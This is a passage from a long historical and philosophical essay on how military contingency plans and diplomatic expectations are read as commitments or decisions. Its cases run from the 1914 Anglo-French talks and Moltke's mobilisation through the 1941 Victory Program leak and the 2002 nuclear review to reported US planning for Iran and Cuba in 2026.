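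The naval arrangement had a stronger effect. The cabinet gave Cambon the coastal assurance before Germany invaded Belgium, and both Cambon and Grey justified it by the position of the fleets. But this assurance alone might not have brought Britain into the war. Grey told the Commons he understood that Germany would not attack the northern French coast if Britain stayed neutral, an offer he dismissed as much too narrow.

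Belgium then brought together ministers who had been divided over France. Britain and the other great powers had guaranteed Belgian neutrality in 1839. On 29 July the cabinet treated defending that neutrality as more a matter of policy than of legal obligation. Asquith noted on 1 August that Belgium had become the main point of controversy. The German foreign ministry had doubted whether it could answer Grey's question about Belgian neutrality, because any reply might reveal part of Germany's campaign plan. By the evening of 2 August the cabinet had decided that a substantial violation would compel Britain to act. On 5 August one minister told his wife that Germany's action in Belgium had united the ministers.

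French expectations may have mattered most through their effect on Grey. He told the cabinet on 1 August that he would resign if it adopted non-intervention at all costs, and Asquith wrote that he would resign too. Ministers who felt no obligation to France therefore had to consider whether they wanted to bring down their own government. Grey's motives were mixed, since he had long thought that a German victory over France would endanger Britain. *The Millstone* concludes that the talks did create a moral commitment, that the cabinet could have refused to honour it, and that Britain would almost certainly have entered the war anyway. The last conclusion rests on hypothetical events, such as a German attack on a British merchant ship inflaming public opinion.

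### When an expectation becomes an obligation

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon sets out principles for such cases in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), including a principle of fidelity that covers promises. Suppose one person deliberately leads another to expect that she will do something. She knows he wants to be sure of it, she acts in order to assure him, and both understand all this. She must then do it unless he releases her or she has a special justification.

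The staff talks do not meet these conditions. Grey kept telling the French that he was not giving them the assurance they wanted, and Poincaré's letter to the king shows that they had understood him. The coastal assurance of 2 August meets the conditions, within its stated limits.

Scanlon's principle does not require a written document. If Grey did tell Cambon repeatedly that Britain would stand by France, meaning to reassure him, he made a promise, and "nothing in writing" was no defence. The better defence was that a foreign secretary could not promise a war on behalf of the cabinet and Parliament, and Cambon, ambassador in London since 1898, knew that. A private promise might still have bound Grey to do what he could, which was to argue for France and resign if he lost.

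Scanlon thinks people can owe something to those who rely on them, even if they made no promise. They must take care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations when those others could lose a lot by relying on them. Anyone who has done this, deliberately or carelessly, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning may be enough. Otherwise, the person who created the expectation may have to compensate those who relied on it or do what they expected.

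Timing therefore matters a great deal in judging the 1912 letter. France had more than twenty months after receiving it to strengthen its northern coast or bring ships back from Toulon. If that was ample notice, France left its coast exposed at its own risk. But the same warning would have been useless in August 1914, with the German fleet perhaps days from the Channel. Grey seems to have recognised this when he told the Commons that France was entitled to know "at once" whether it could depend on British support.

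The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick gave reliance a larger role, arguing in *Voluntary Obligations and Normative Powers* (1972) that promises themselves bind because the promiser knowingly induces somebody to rely on her. Joseph Raz, who replied to him in the same symposium, thought that promising was a power to bind oneself that did not depend on anyone's reliance. On Raz's view, Grey's statement that he was making no engagement largely settles whether he had promised. On MacCormick's view, it also matters what the French did because of Britain's conduct, and whether the British knew the French were doing it.

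France relied little on the British army. General Joseph Joffre, the chief of the French general staff, wrote that it would be prudent not to depend on English forces in his plans, and none of the orders for the French war plan of 1914 mentioned British help. Joffre did leave the 110 miles between Mézières and the sea to a British force that might never arrive, but he had chosen to put his own armies further east for an offensive. France has a stronger case at sea. British ministers knew that its northern coast was unprotected, and they benefited from having the French fleet in the Mediterranean. Yet France would probably have concentrated its fleet there anyway, so British encouragement only partly explains why the coast was exposed.

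A written disclaimer can prevent conduct from amounting to a promise, provided the other side reads it and has no good reason to think it insincere. It doesn't remove every duty to people who rely on its author anyway, especially if he sees them doing so, profits from it and carries on as before. The same limits would apply if an AI developer such as Anthropic reserved the right to change a safety policy that others relied on. On this view, Britain owed France in 1914 either protection for the French coast or enough notice to move the fleet, but not an army. Readers who believe Nicolson's account will think Britain owed more, while those who give more weight to the twenty months of notice will think it owed less.

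### An alliance with a promise but no plan

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gained a treaty promise when they joined NATO in 2004. Under Article 5 of the treaty, members regard an attack on one as an attack on all, though each takes the action it "deems necessary". NATO had a plan for defending Poland, called Eagle Guardian, but none for the three Baltic states. Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008 led them to press for one.

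American diplomatic cables, which WikiLeaks obtained and *The Guardian* reported in December 2010, show why planning to defend the Baltic states was awkward for NATO. In October 2009 the American ambassador to NATO, Ivo Daalder, explained that the Baltic governments saw Russia as a future risk and wanted a plan against it, while NATO had maintained since the Cold War that Russia was no longer a threat. In January 2010 NATO's Military Committee agreed to extend Eagle Guardian, the plan for defending Poland, to the three Baltic countries. The State Department welcomed the decision in a cable sent under Hillary Clinton's name, but wanted allies not to discuss it in public, arguing that publicity would reduce the plan's military value and needlessly increase tension with Russia. Barack Obama had already said openly in Prague in 2009 that NATO should have contingency plans for new threats, so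 the department was trying to keep secret only which countries this plan covered and how.

The Baltic governments had good reason to worry about the missing plan, even though a plan would not have proved that their allies would fight. Suppose a government is 80% confident that NATO would defend it. It thinks a willing alliance would have a plan 95% of the time, and an unwilling one 80% of the time, because military staffs plan for most things. Finding a plan raises the government's confidence only to about 83%, but finding none lowers it to 50%, because a willing alliance would rarely lack one.

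Eagle Guardian also had practical value. *The Guardian* reported that planners had identified nine American, British, German and Polish divisions for the defence of Poland and the Baltic states. An ally whose officers have helped to assign divisions and choose ports would find it harder to claim in a crisis that it has no means of helping, although it could still decide that sending the divisions is unnecessary.

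Because the plan was secret, it could reassure the three governments, whose own officers could read it, but not their voters. It could do little to deter Russia unless the Russians found out about it.

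## Plans that rivals and the public take as decisions

On 4 December 1941, the *Chicago Tribune* printed long extracts from a secret American military document under the headline "F.D.R.'s War Plans!" The United States was still at peace, and Franklin D. Roosevelt had promised voters a year earlier not to send their sons into foreign wars. His opponents took the document as proof that he had decided to break that promise. Three days later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and on 11 December Adolf Hitler cited the story when he declared war on the United States.

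### What the Tribune printed

Popular accounts such as American Heritage's *The Big Leak* (2025), by the historian Thomas Fleming, identify the leaked document as Rainbow Five, a joint army and navy plan for fighting Germany, Italy and Japan alongside Britain. But the FBI investigated the leak, and its June 1942 summary, in the National Security Archive (1942), gives the title as the "Army and Navy Estimate of the United States Over-all Production Requirements" of 11 September 1941, commonly known as the Victory Program. The bureau had one of the 35 copies, and it listed officers who had written the document as witnesses that the *Tribune* had quoted it word for word.

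Rainbow Five set out what American forces would do in a war, while the Victory Program estimated the men and equipment they would need to win one. According to HistoryNet, Roosevelt had asked in July 1941 what the country would have to produce to defeat its "potential enemies". Major Albert Wedemeyer, who wrote most of the army's part, told Fleming that the government was spending billions on arms without a clear idea of what it might need. He thought knowing this was important whether or not the country went to war. He opposed going to war and attended meetings of America First, the main antiwar group.

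The estimate's strategy assumed that Britain and the Soviet Union could not beat Germany alone, and that the United States would concentrate on Germany and stay on the defensive against Japan. The armed forces would grow to ten million men, and half of them would go to Europe. Wedemeyer calculated that the forces could not be ready for large operations before 1 July 1943. The *Tribune* reported this as the date fixed for invading Europe, but it was a date for being ready, like the 1 September deadline in the German orders of April 1939. Nobody had yet decided to attack on either date.

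### How Congress and allies read it

House leaders, alarmed by the story, held up an $8.2 billion arms bill for more than two hours. One Republican declared that the nation had been "betrayed", and another asked why the president didn't deny the report if it was untrue. Senator Burton Wheeler said the story proved everything he had been saying. In his 1962 memoirs, he admitted that he had given the plan to the *Tribune*'s reporter.

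Roosevelt's press secretary, Stephen Early, would not confirm or deny that the document was genuine, but said the army and navy customarily planned for all possible emergencies. This was true, and HistoryNet notes that the War Department even had a plan for war with Britain, War Plan Red. But Fleming finds the defence absurd here, because the *Tribune* had also printed the president's letter ordering the work. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, went further and assured leading congressmen that there were no plans for an American expeditionary force. The House passed the arms bill the next day.

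Roosevelt's opponents had a reasonable case. Militaries often write routine plans like War Plan Red whether or not anyone intends to act on them. It is less common for a president to order an estimate himself, about a war already under way, so readers were right to give this one more weight. Still, a president who meant only to arm Britain would also have wanted to know how many aircraft his factories had to build. Roosevelt also needed Congress to declare war, and in August the House had come within one vote of refusing to extend the draft.

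Even the planners disagreed about the document. Rear Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, who had overseen the navy's part, told the FBI's director that all the naval officers thought the plan impractical and ill-advised. Foreign readers saw only the finished text, which the British press treated as a sign of hope. American government broadcasters sent the story abroad by shortwave as evidence that the country was determined to defeat Germany and its allies.

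### How Berlin used it

The German embassy cabled the story to Berlin, where officials analysed it as the "Roosevelt War Plan". German spokesmen publicly mocked it as the work of "some crazy general", but on 6 December the navy's commander, Admiral Erich Raeder, gave Hitler a report that stressed the 1943 date. He argued that Germany should defeat Britain before then, and that it no longer made sense to restrain German submarines for fear of provoking the United States.

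Hitler returned to Berlin on 9 December and discussed the plan with Raeder and other commanders for two days. According to Fleming, he told the Reichstag on 11 December that American newspapers had revealed a plan by Roosevelt showing that "his intention was to attack Germany in 1943". Within a week, the *Tribune* had presented Wedemeyer's estimate of when an army could be ready as the date for an invasion, and Hitler had used it as evidence of Roosevelt's intention.

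On 14 December the German high command's staff sent Hitler a study of the plan. They proposed going on the defensive in Russia, driving the British from the Mediterranean and fortifying the Atlantic coast before the Americans could arrive. Hitler agreed at first but soon refused to allow a general withdrawal in Russia, and HistoryNet concludes that the new strategy was never put into effect. Hitler had already ended the offensive in Russia with Directive 39, which he signed on 8 December and which gave the early winter as the reason. Fleming nevertheless presents the directive as a result of the study.

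The staff had also relied too heavily on the 1943 date. American troops landed on Guadalcanal in August 1942 and in North Africa that November, but the invasion of northern France did not begin until June 1944.

### Did the reading change anything?

Hitler had other reasons for war. American warships were escorting supplies as far as Iceland, under orders to shoot at German vessels on sight. In late November his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, had promised the Japanese ambassador that Germany would join a war between Japan and the United States. Fleming calls this promise unauthorised, but by the early hours of 5 December Ribbentrop had Hitler's approval for a draft treaty containing the same commitment. Berlin had barely had time to receive the *Tribune* story by then. Hitler also let his submarines attack American ships before his conferences with Raeder were over.

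Hitler could have believed the story without its affecting his decision. Suppose that making an enemy of the United States would do Germany 100 units of harm if the Americans would otherwise have stayed out, and no extra harm if they were coming in anyway. Suppose too that declaring war at once would gain Germany 20 units by freeing its submarines and keeping Japan in the fight. Declaring war is then worthwhile if the chance of the Americans coming in anyway is above 80%. If Hitler already put that chance at 90% and the leak raised it to 95%, he would have declared war either way. The leak could have changed his decision only if he had started below 80%, and the draft treaty suggests that he hadn't.

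Hitler's speech is weak evidence of his motives. He was telling Germans why they had to fight another great power, and he could use a published American plan to present the war as forced on him. Raeder's report is better evidence that the leak mattered, since he wrote it for Hitler alone. But Raeder had long wanted to loosen the restrictions on submarines, and may have used the plan to support a case he would have made anyway.

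Fleming suspects that Roosevelt arranged the leak to goad Hitler into declaring war. If so, the plan was a signal that Berlin mistook for an index. However, HistoryNet finds no hard evidence for the theory.

Germany had no plan for war with the United States when it declared war. In Fleming's account, the German staff officer Walter Warlimont told his chief on 11 December that they had never considered such a war. If an American spy had searched Berlin's safes that autumn and found no plan, he might have concluded that Germany meant to stay at peace with the United States. A missing plan is good evidence of peaceful intentions only where leaders consult their planners before deciding.

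### Seven countries in a nuclear review

In March 2002 the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the classified Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Pentagon had told Congress what nuclear forces the United States needed and why. The review named China, Russia, Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Libya and Syria in connection with contingencies for which the forces should be ready. These contingencies included an Iraqi attack on Israel, a North Korean attack on South Korea and a confrontation over Taiwan. The review described one involving Russia as plausible but not expected.

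Much of the coverage treated the countries as a target list. China said it was shocked, Russia asked for an explanation, and North Korea threatened to reconsider its agreements with Washington. A *New York Times* editorial compared the United States to a rogue state. Secretary of State Colin Powell replied that the review was sound military planning and that no nuclear strike was in prospect. Vice-President Dick Cheney dismissed the idea that the government was preparing pre-emptive strikes on seven countries.

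Their defence was accurate, since the United States has used no nuclear weapon against any of the seven. It was also awkward, because nuclear planning deters adversaries only if they believe a president might act on it. Powell acknowledged this when he said it was useful for potential adversaries to be uncertain. Officials therefore had to reassure the public that they had decided nothing, without leading North Korea to believe it was safe.

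American forces have since attacked four of the seven countries with conventional weapons: Iraq from 2003, Libya in 2011, the Syrian government's forces in 2017 and 2018, and Iran in 2025 and 2026. The list was a fairly good sign of where Washington expected trouble, but most of the seven were already obvious from the news.

North Korea cited the review again in October 2002, during a dispute over its secret uranium programme. The government said that its inclusion among the targets, together with Bush's phrase "axis of evil", was a declaration of war. As with Hitler, the complaint does not show that the plan changed North Korean policy, because the country had begun seeking enrichment technology several years earlier. The review may have strengthened the programme's supporters, but it also gave the government something to blame.

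### No war plans on his desk

On 23 May 2002 George W. Bush said in Berlin, beside the German chancellor, that he had "no war plans on my desk" for Iraq. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that Bush had asked his defence secretary about the Iraq war plan in November 2001, and that General Tommy Franks, who would command the invasion, had briefed Bush on his work on the plan at the end of December. Franks briefed him several more times before the Berlin visit. In July 2002 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service told Tony Blair, the prime minister, after visiting Washington that officials there now saw military action as inevitable. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003.

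Bush's words may have been literally true, since no finished plan was waiting for his signature. Grey's answer to Jowett in 1911 was accurate in the same narrow way. Bush may not have decided on war by May, since Woodward dates the final decision to January 2003, though others put it much earlier. But war did come, and the reports of planning were a better sign of it than Bush's statement that he had "no war plans on my desk."

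Officials could have described the Iraq planning in 2002 as prudent, as Powell had described the nuclear review two months before the Berlin visit. The description would have fitted both, so a listener could not have used it to tell which one would lead to war. Deployments were a better guide. By late 2002 the United States was moving more troops and equipment to Kuwait than it could easily keep there for long.

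### What collections of misreadings leave out

A collection of misread contingency plans would leave out Iraq, because leaders carried out that plan. Once a plan is carried out, people call it preparation for war instead of a contingency plan, and they rarely write about the observers who read it correctly. Such collections therefore can't show how often observers misread plans.

If governments took 100 leaked plans as decisions, they might be right 90 times or only 30 times. An author who needs ten vivid misreadings could find them in either case and would write much the same book. A reader who learned from that book to dismiss leaked plans would be wrong 90 times in the first case and 30 times in the second.

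Studies of surprise attack have the opposite bias, because they concentrate on plans and warnings that governments wrongly discounted and leave out the many that governments rightly ignored. Readers of those studies may learn to treat every plan as a decision.

Outcomes are also an imperfect guide to intentions. On 10 January 1940, a German aircraft came down in Belgium carrying papers about an imminent attack through Belgium and the Netherlands. Some Allied officials suspected a trick, and no attack came that month. Hitler had intended one, but he postponed it, partly because of the weather, and his generals then changed the plan that the Allies had seen. Germany invaded both countries on 10 May. Anyone who judged the papers in February by what had happened so far would have wrongly concluded that those who believed them were mistaken.

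For a fairer test, a researcher would list plans without knowing what became of them, such as every war plan in one staff's files from a given decade. The researcher would then record what the leaders did in each case and, if rivals had learned of the plan, how those rivals interpreted it. The list would have to include plans that rivals dismissed, since some of those would turn out to be decisions.

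Even a complete archive would not record why plans leak. Officials may leak a plan to stop it, to frighten a rival or to embarrass a president, as Wheeler did. Plans that leak may therefore differ from those that stay secret. Someone who reads that an army, or an AI company, has rehearsed for a crisis usually doesn't know how many similar rehearsals went unreported.

### American plans for Iran in 2026

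Press reports on American planning in 2026 avoid part of this problem, because reporters described the plans before anyone knew how they would turn out. But these plans are still a small sample that journalists chose for their news value.

In mid-February the United States was building up forces around Iran while the two governments negotiated over Iran's nuclear programme. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 19 February that the White House saw a little progress but the two sides were still very far apart on some issues. By the end of the month American and Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran. Observers who took the build-up as a sign of war were right about what followed, but the bombing doesn't show whether the president had already decided to attack when the ships set out.

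In March reporters learned that the Pentagon was preparing for possible ground operations. The president's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, replied that the Pentagon's job was to give the commander-in-chief "maximum optionality" and that this did not mean he had made a decision. According to CBS News' *Trump administration making heavy preparations for potential use of ground troops*, Donald Trump told reporters that he was not putting troops anywhere, then added, "If I were, I certainly wouldn't tell you."

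Leavitt's statement was correct, but it gave listeners no way to judge whether a ground operation was coming. According to Newswav's *US troops deployment in West Asia gives Trump "maximum optionality" in war*, she added that the president would never tell the media of such a decision, "so as not to tip off our enemy". If she would have given the same answer whether or not he had decided, then under Bayes' rule her denial should not make a listener think a secret decision more or less likely.

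In May, Trump called off strikes that he said he had been "an hour away" from ordering. Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* (2026) reports that, according to American officials, he had not decided to strike, though some of them had expected him to make that decision at a meeting planned for that week. A president may have reasons to exaggerate how close he came, since a threat he nearly carried out may frighten an opponent more than an option he was still considering.

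The military was also preparing a mission to seize Iran's highly enriched uranium, which Iran could use to make nuclear weapons. Bertrand and Cohen reported in *US military rushed to prepare ground mission to capture Iran's uranium* that America's top general made a secret trip to Florida in late May for a briefing on the plan, and that Trump paused the mission. One of their sources said the mission carried many risks, including severe Iranian retaliation, as cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump paused US ground mission to capture Iran's enriched uranium*.

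Lillis, Winkie and colleagues (2026), in *Iran Sealed Uranium Cache and Placed Mines Amid Fears of US Operation*, found that Iran had meanwhile collapsed tunnels and mined entrances at its storage sites, making a seizure harder. These precautions made sense even if Iran's leaders thought a raid unlikely. But they also made the uranium riskier to retrieve, even for the Iranians themselves, so an option that Trump had not chosen made a peace agreement harder to carry out.

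In June planners were working on a version for use if the two sides reached a deal, in which American troops would help Department of Energy specialists find and remove the uranium. Officials quoted in CBS News' *U.S. military making plans to secure Iran's nuclear materials* called this routine contingency planning and said that nobody had decided on an operation. Before April, the Pentagon had examined a similar concept that also involved the department's nuclear specialists. Someone who saw only a list of the units involved could not have told whether Washington was preparing to launch a raid or to carry out a deal.

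The ceasefire collapsed in July, and by 25 July the New York Post was reporting that the US government was again considering a seizure, according to Ynet's *US mulls sending special forces into Iran* (2026). Apparently, no seizure had taken place by late November. On 18 November the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, said he could not say where Iran's material was, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع*. CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported on 27 November that the war was still going on and that Trump was suggesting Iran had until the new year to agree to peace.

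### American plans for Cuba in 2026

Cuba's leaders had a precedent in mind from January, when American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. In March Trump said that "Cuba is next". In May the CIA's director brought one of the men from the raid to talks in Havana and introduced him as the person who had killed Cubans in Caracas. Officials nevertheless told the Associated Press (2026) that month that the United States was not looking at imminent military action. Unlike Leavitt's denial, this one could be checked against events, and no attack followed in the next six months.

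In July CBS News' *Senior defense officials looking at Cuba military options* reported that planners had examined an air assault by thousands of soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. The officials who described the plan stressed that neither Trump nor the Pentagon had decided on an operation. They also said that a shift towards Cuba was unlikely while the war with Iran continued. This was more informative than saying that no decision had been made, because it gave a reason that outsiders could check.

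The planning reached the army's reserves in September, when they were asked in an internal message whether they could supply military police, medical staff and other support units. CBS News' *U.S. military lays groundwork for potential action around Cuba* reported that these might be needed in 90 to 120 days. The message did not name Cuba, though two officials linked it to the planning for the island. Asking reservists whether they are available is a weaker sign of a decision to act than calling them up, since a military staff may only want to know whether its plan would work.

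On 12 November the radio host Hugh Hewitt asked Trump whether he would be comfortable with a week-long campaign in Cuba. Trump said he would "certainly consider that". The next day the Cuban president, Miguel Díaz-Canel, wrote that Cuba would resist any aggression and was preparing for that danger. He told a local defence council that his government had activated its wartime structures while the country was still at peace.

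The betting site Polymarket then announced that Cuba was preparing for an "imminent" American intervention. Freedom Bunker's *Cuba Braces For War After Trump Says He Wants It “Done”* (2026) notes that the site's own customers put the chance of a strike by the end of the year at just 9%. Díaz-Canel had described preparations for a possible intervention, but the announcement presented them as a forecast. Cuba's drills could have been a sensible precaution even if the chance of a strike was only 9%.

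On 30 November the Spanish newspaper ABC published its own investigation of the plans. Infobae's *El plan militar de Donald Trump para Cuba según periódico ABC* (2026) called them Trump's military plan in its headline, much as the *Tribune* had done with Roosevelt, but reported in its first paragraph that Trump had given no order. It also noted that Hewitt, not the White House, had come up with the seven days.

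By 1 December, Trump had still not ordered an attack. This was only weak evidence that he had decided against one, because the period in which the army might need its reservists, counted from 25 September, would run from around Christmas to late January.

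## Plans that bind the leaders who own them

In a crisis, a leader may have only one plan she can use, even if she has given no order and made no promise. Suppose the cabinet in the port example would rather send aircraft than the two brigades. Planners would have to arrange airfields, fuel and landing rights, which could take weeks.

Suppose the cabinet thinks sending aircraft would be 20 points better than sending the brigades, but that each day of delay would lose 2 points. If the staff had to plan the air operation from scratch, the three-week delay would lose 42 points, and the cabinet would send the brigades only because nobody had prepared the alternative in peacetime. With an old air plan that the staff could update in six days, the delay would lose only 12 points and the cabinet would send aircraft.

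The cabinet also has to trust the staff's figure of three weeks. Ministers can't check a railway timetable overnight, and most of the officers who could check it wrote the plan. Those officers may have spent a year on the brigades. That year is no reason to keep the plan, but people who have worked on something for so long are seldom the best judges of whether to drop it.

### The Kaiser's question

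At five in the afternoon on 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered Germany to mobilise. The order, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization* (1914), is two sentences long. The army and navy were to prepare for war according to their mobilisation plans, and 2 August would be the first day of mobilisation. The plans contained everything else, including an attack on France through Belgium, although the dispute that led to the order was with Russia.

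Soon afterwards a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London, reporting Sir Edward Grey's offer to guarantee that France would stay out of the war if Germany did not attack France. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, was on his way back to his office when the Kaiser recalled him to the palace. Moltke describes what followed in his *Erinnerungen Briefe Dokumente 1877-1916* (1922).

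Wilhelm was delighted and told Moltke that they would march east with the whole army. Moltke answered that this was impossible because nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions. He said the deployment took a full year of laborious work and could not be altered once settled. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men without supplies. "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," Wilhelm replied. The uncle, also called Helmuth von Moltke, had planned Prussia's victories over Austria and France.

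Wilhelm and Moltke eventually compromised. The army would deploy as planned, with most of its strength facing France, and Moltke could then move forces of any size to the east. But the plan required the 16th Division to occupy Luxembourg on the first day, because the army needed the railways there. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, objected that this would threaten France and make the British guarantee worthless. Without consulting Moltke, Wilhelm told an aide to telegraph the division to halt. Moltke protested that he needed the Luxembourg lines, and Wilhelm told him to use others.

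Moltke went home in tears and refused to sign the written confirmation of the order. At eleven that night the Kaiser sent for him again. King George V had replied that he knew of no British guarantee and that there must have been a misunderstanding. The Kaiser told Moltke he could now do what he liked, and Moltke sent the division into Luxembourg.

Moltke wrote this account in November 1914, ill and recently dismissed, without notes and for his wife alone. He warned that some dates might be wrong. For example, he places the British promise to protect the French coast before Germany mobilised, but the cabinet did not agree to it until 2 August. His widow published the account to defend him against those who blamed him for losing the war, but it doesn't make him look especially good, which is some reason to trust it.

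### Could the army have turned east?

Germany had once had a plan for sending most of its army east. The general staff updated it until 1913, then dropped it because they expected France to join any war between Germany and Russia. HistoryNet points out that Moltke did not mention this plan to the Kaiser. By August 1914 it would have been of limited use, because the army had grown and every train would have had to be rescheduled. Still, revising an old plan is usually quicker than writing a new one, so by dropping it the staff had made their later answer, that the army could not be sent east, closer to the truth.

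General Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the general staff's railway department, argued after the war that the German army could have turned east. In *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* (1925), he examined the deployment plans Germany had made since 1871. According to Weapons and Warfare, he used tables and charts to show how four armies could have moved from the west to fight Russia. Barbara Tuchman, who made the claim famous in *The Guns of August* (1962), wrote that they could have been in place by 15 August, leaving three armies to face France.

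Staabs's case is plausible because mobilisation had barely begun. Reservists needed several days to reach their depots, so most troop trains had not yet left. But Staabs was defending the reputation of his old department, which Moltke's published words had made look helpless, and he had years to work out what Moltke would have had to arrange in days. Delivering a million men to eastern stations is also easier than feeding them there and putting them to use. The two generals disagreed less than the story suggests, since Moltke had accepted that evening that large forces could go east once the deployment was complete. Late in August he sent two corps from the western front to East Prussia.

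Apart from the railway problem, Moltke refused because France was already mobilising. He did not believe that two mobilised armies would agree to leave each other alone, or that Britain could stop France from attacking Germany from behind. He asked for temporary possession of the French fortresses of Verdun and Toul as security, but the others rejected this as an insult to Britain. Years earlier he had told the foreign ministry that if Russia declared war and France's attitude was doubtful, Germany should declare war on France immediately. He would therefore probably have opposed turning east even if a timetable for it had been ready.

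The Kaiser could have weighed this strategic argument as well as any general, but he had no way to check the technical one. He passed on the technical argument in a telegram to George V, which Weapons and Warfare quotes, saying that he could not countermand the mobilisation for "technical reasons".

### War by timetable

The English historian A. J. P. Taylor made such timetables his main explanation of the war. In *War by Timetable* (1969), he argued that Europe's general staffs had built their plans around speed, so that once one power mobilised, the others dared not wait. Most armies could mobilise and then stay behind their frontiers, but the German army's plan required it to invade Belgium as soon as it mobilised.

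Moltke's own account explains part of the hurry. His predecessor, Count Alfred von Schlieffen, had wanted the army's right wing to march through the southern Netherlands as well as Belgium. Moltke decided to leave the Netherlands alone to avoid adding another enemy. The right wing then had to pass through the narrow gap between Aachen and the Dutch border, which meant taking the Belgian fortress of Liège almost at once, before the Belgians could wreck the railway. This change removed most of the time for negotiating after mobilisation. The German historian Gerhard Ritter found that the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, learned of the planned attack on Liège only on 31 July. Until then, he had been conducting diplomacy without knowing how little time the army would leave him.

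Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary to avoid provoking Germany. His generals objected that they had no workable plan for this, and that improvising one would disrupt any later general mobilisation. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, and approved it again the next day. The cancellation showed that a ruler could stop mobilisation, at least briefly, but the generals' warning about partial mobilisation still helped to change his mind.

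Marc Trachtenberg, the historian who doubted that audience costs bind leaders, rejected Taylor's explanation in a 1990–91 article on the meaning of mobilisation. He agreed that general mobilisation meant war in 1914, but he argued that the politicians knew this when they chose to mobilise, and so had not lost control to a timetable. Germany had warned Russia on 29 July that further Russian mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise too. Sazonov had come to think war unavoidable, so he pressed the Tsar to go ahead.

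Other historians put still more weight on choice. Herwig, in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, argues that small groups of men in each capital decided on war deliberately, for reasons of power politics. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, concludes that Germany's leaders consciously risked war to improve a position they saw as worsening, and that some of the soldiers among them wanted war.

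Moltke's memorandum of 29 July to the chancellor, translated as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914), closely resembles Taylor's account. Moltke wrote that Austria would have to mobilise fully against Russia, Germany would have to support Austria, Russia would mobilise the rest of its army and France would join in, unless something close to a miracle prevented it. He added that Germany's military position was getting worse every day. But he was pressing for an early decision at the time, and presenting the steps as unavoidable helped him argue for taking the next one. Historians who find the language of necessity in the generals' papers therefore have to ask whether the generals were describing a real constraint or trying to persuade their readers.

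The political scientist Jack Levy takes a position between these. He thinks leaders' interests, the alliances and each state's domestic problems had already made war likely when the Austrian archduke was assassinated in June. Leaders had a little room for manoeuvre, and less as the crisis went on. This view seems to fit the evening of 1 August best. Wilhelm had encouraged Austria in early July, when he still had many choices, and by the time he wanted to confine the war to Russia he had only one deployment plan. The timetable did more to turn an eastern war into an invasion of Belgium and France than to cause a war. It remains uncertain how tightly the timetable constrained him, because King George's telegram ended the argument after about six hours.

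Historians also disagree about the plan itself. In the traditional account, Schlieffen left a blueprint for victory in a 1905 memorandum, and Moltke spoiled it. Since 1999 some have argued that the memorandum relied on divisions that did not exist and was really a plea for a larger army, and that retired officers turned it into a lost masterplan in the 1920s so they could blame Moltke. Others reply that it did express Schlieffen's intentions for a war against France. Gross, Storz and colleagues include the German deployment plans from 1893 to 1914 in an appendix, so readers can compare the memorandum with what the staff prepared.

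In his notes, Moltke credited Schlieffen with the plan to march through Belgium and the Netherlands years before those officers published their histories. The notes do not show that Moltke felt bound by every detail, and he had changed an important one himself. In any case, the plan that stood in the Kaiser's way was the 1914 deployment plan, which both sides agree sent most of the army west.

### Choosing from what the staff has prepared

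The American political scientist Graham Allison gave the general explanation in a 1969 article and in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his book on the Cuban missile crisis. His organisational process model treats a government as a loose group of organisations, each with routines it has learned and rehearsed, whereas people usually explain a government's action as if one person had weighed the options and picked the best. Leaders can decide which routine to start, and sometimes combine several, but they can rarely get an organisation to do something complicated that it has not practised. Under this model, predicting what an army will do next month starts with what it was ready to do last month.

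In October 1962 some of Kennedy's advisers wanted a small air strike that would hit only the Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to Allison, the air force instead offered a much larger attack of about 500 sorties, drawn from its existing invasion plans. It also classed the missiles as mobile, so it could not promise to destroy them all before some had moved. After Kennedy had chosen a blockade, civilian specialists re-examined the question and judged that the missiles were harder to move than this classification suggested, which made a limited strike more promising than the president had understood. Allison relied heavily on memoirs and interviews for the first edition of his book. He and Philip Zelikow revised it in 1999, after Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings had become available.

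The Gulf of Tonkin crisis of August 1964 only partly fits the model. *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (Bouchard, 1988) reports that by June American planners had contingency plans and target lists for bombing North Vietnam, and that officials had drafted a congressional resolution authorising military action. On 2 August North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer *Maddox*. Lieutenant Commander Winston Cornelius, who briefed President Lyndon Johnson, had drafted an order on his own initiative to send the ship back into the gulf. Johnson asked for his recommendation, saw the draft and approved it immediately. The admiral commanding the Seventh Fleet had already given the same order.

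But Johnson also had the bombing plans on 2 August, and he ruled out reprisals. He ordered air strikes only after reports of a second attack on 4 August, which historians now think almost certainly did not happen. Congress passed the resolution three days later. The preparations let him act within hours once he wanted to, but they had not forced him to act two days earlier.

### The exiles in Guatemala

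When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, he took over responsibility for a group of Cuban exiles whom the CIA was training in Guatemala to overthrow Fidel Castro. Dwight Eisenhower had approved the programme in March 1960, when the agency planned to slip small groups of guerrillas into Cuba. By the end of that year it was preparing to land a brigade instead.

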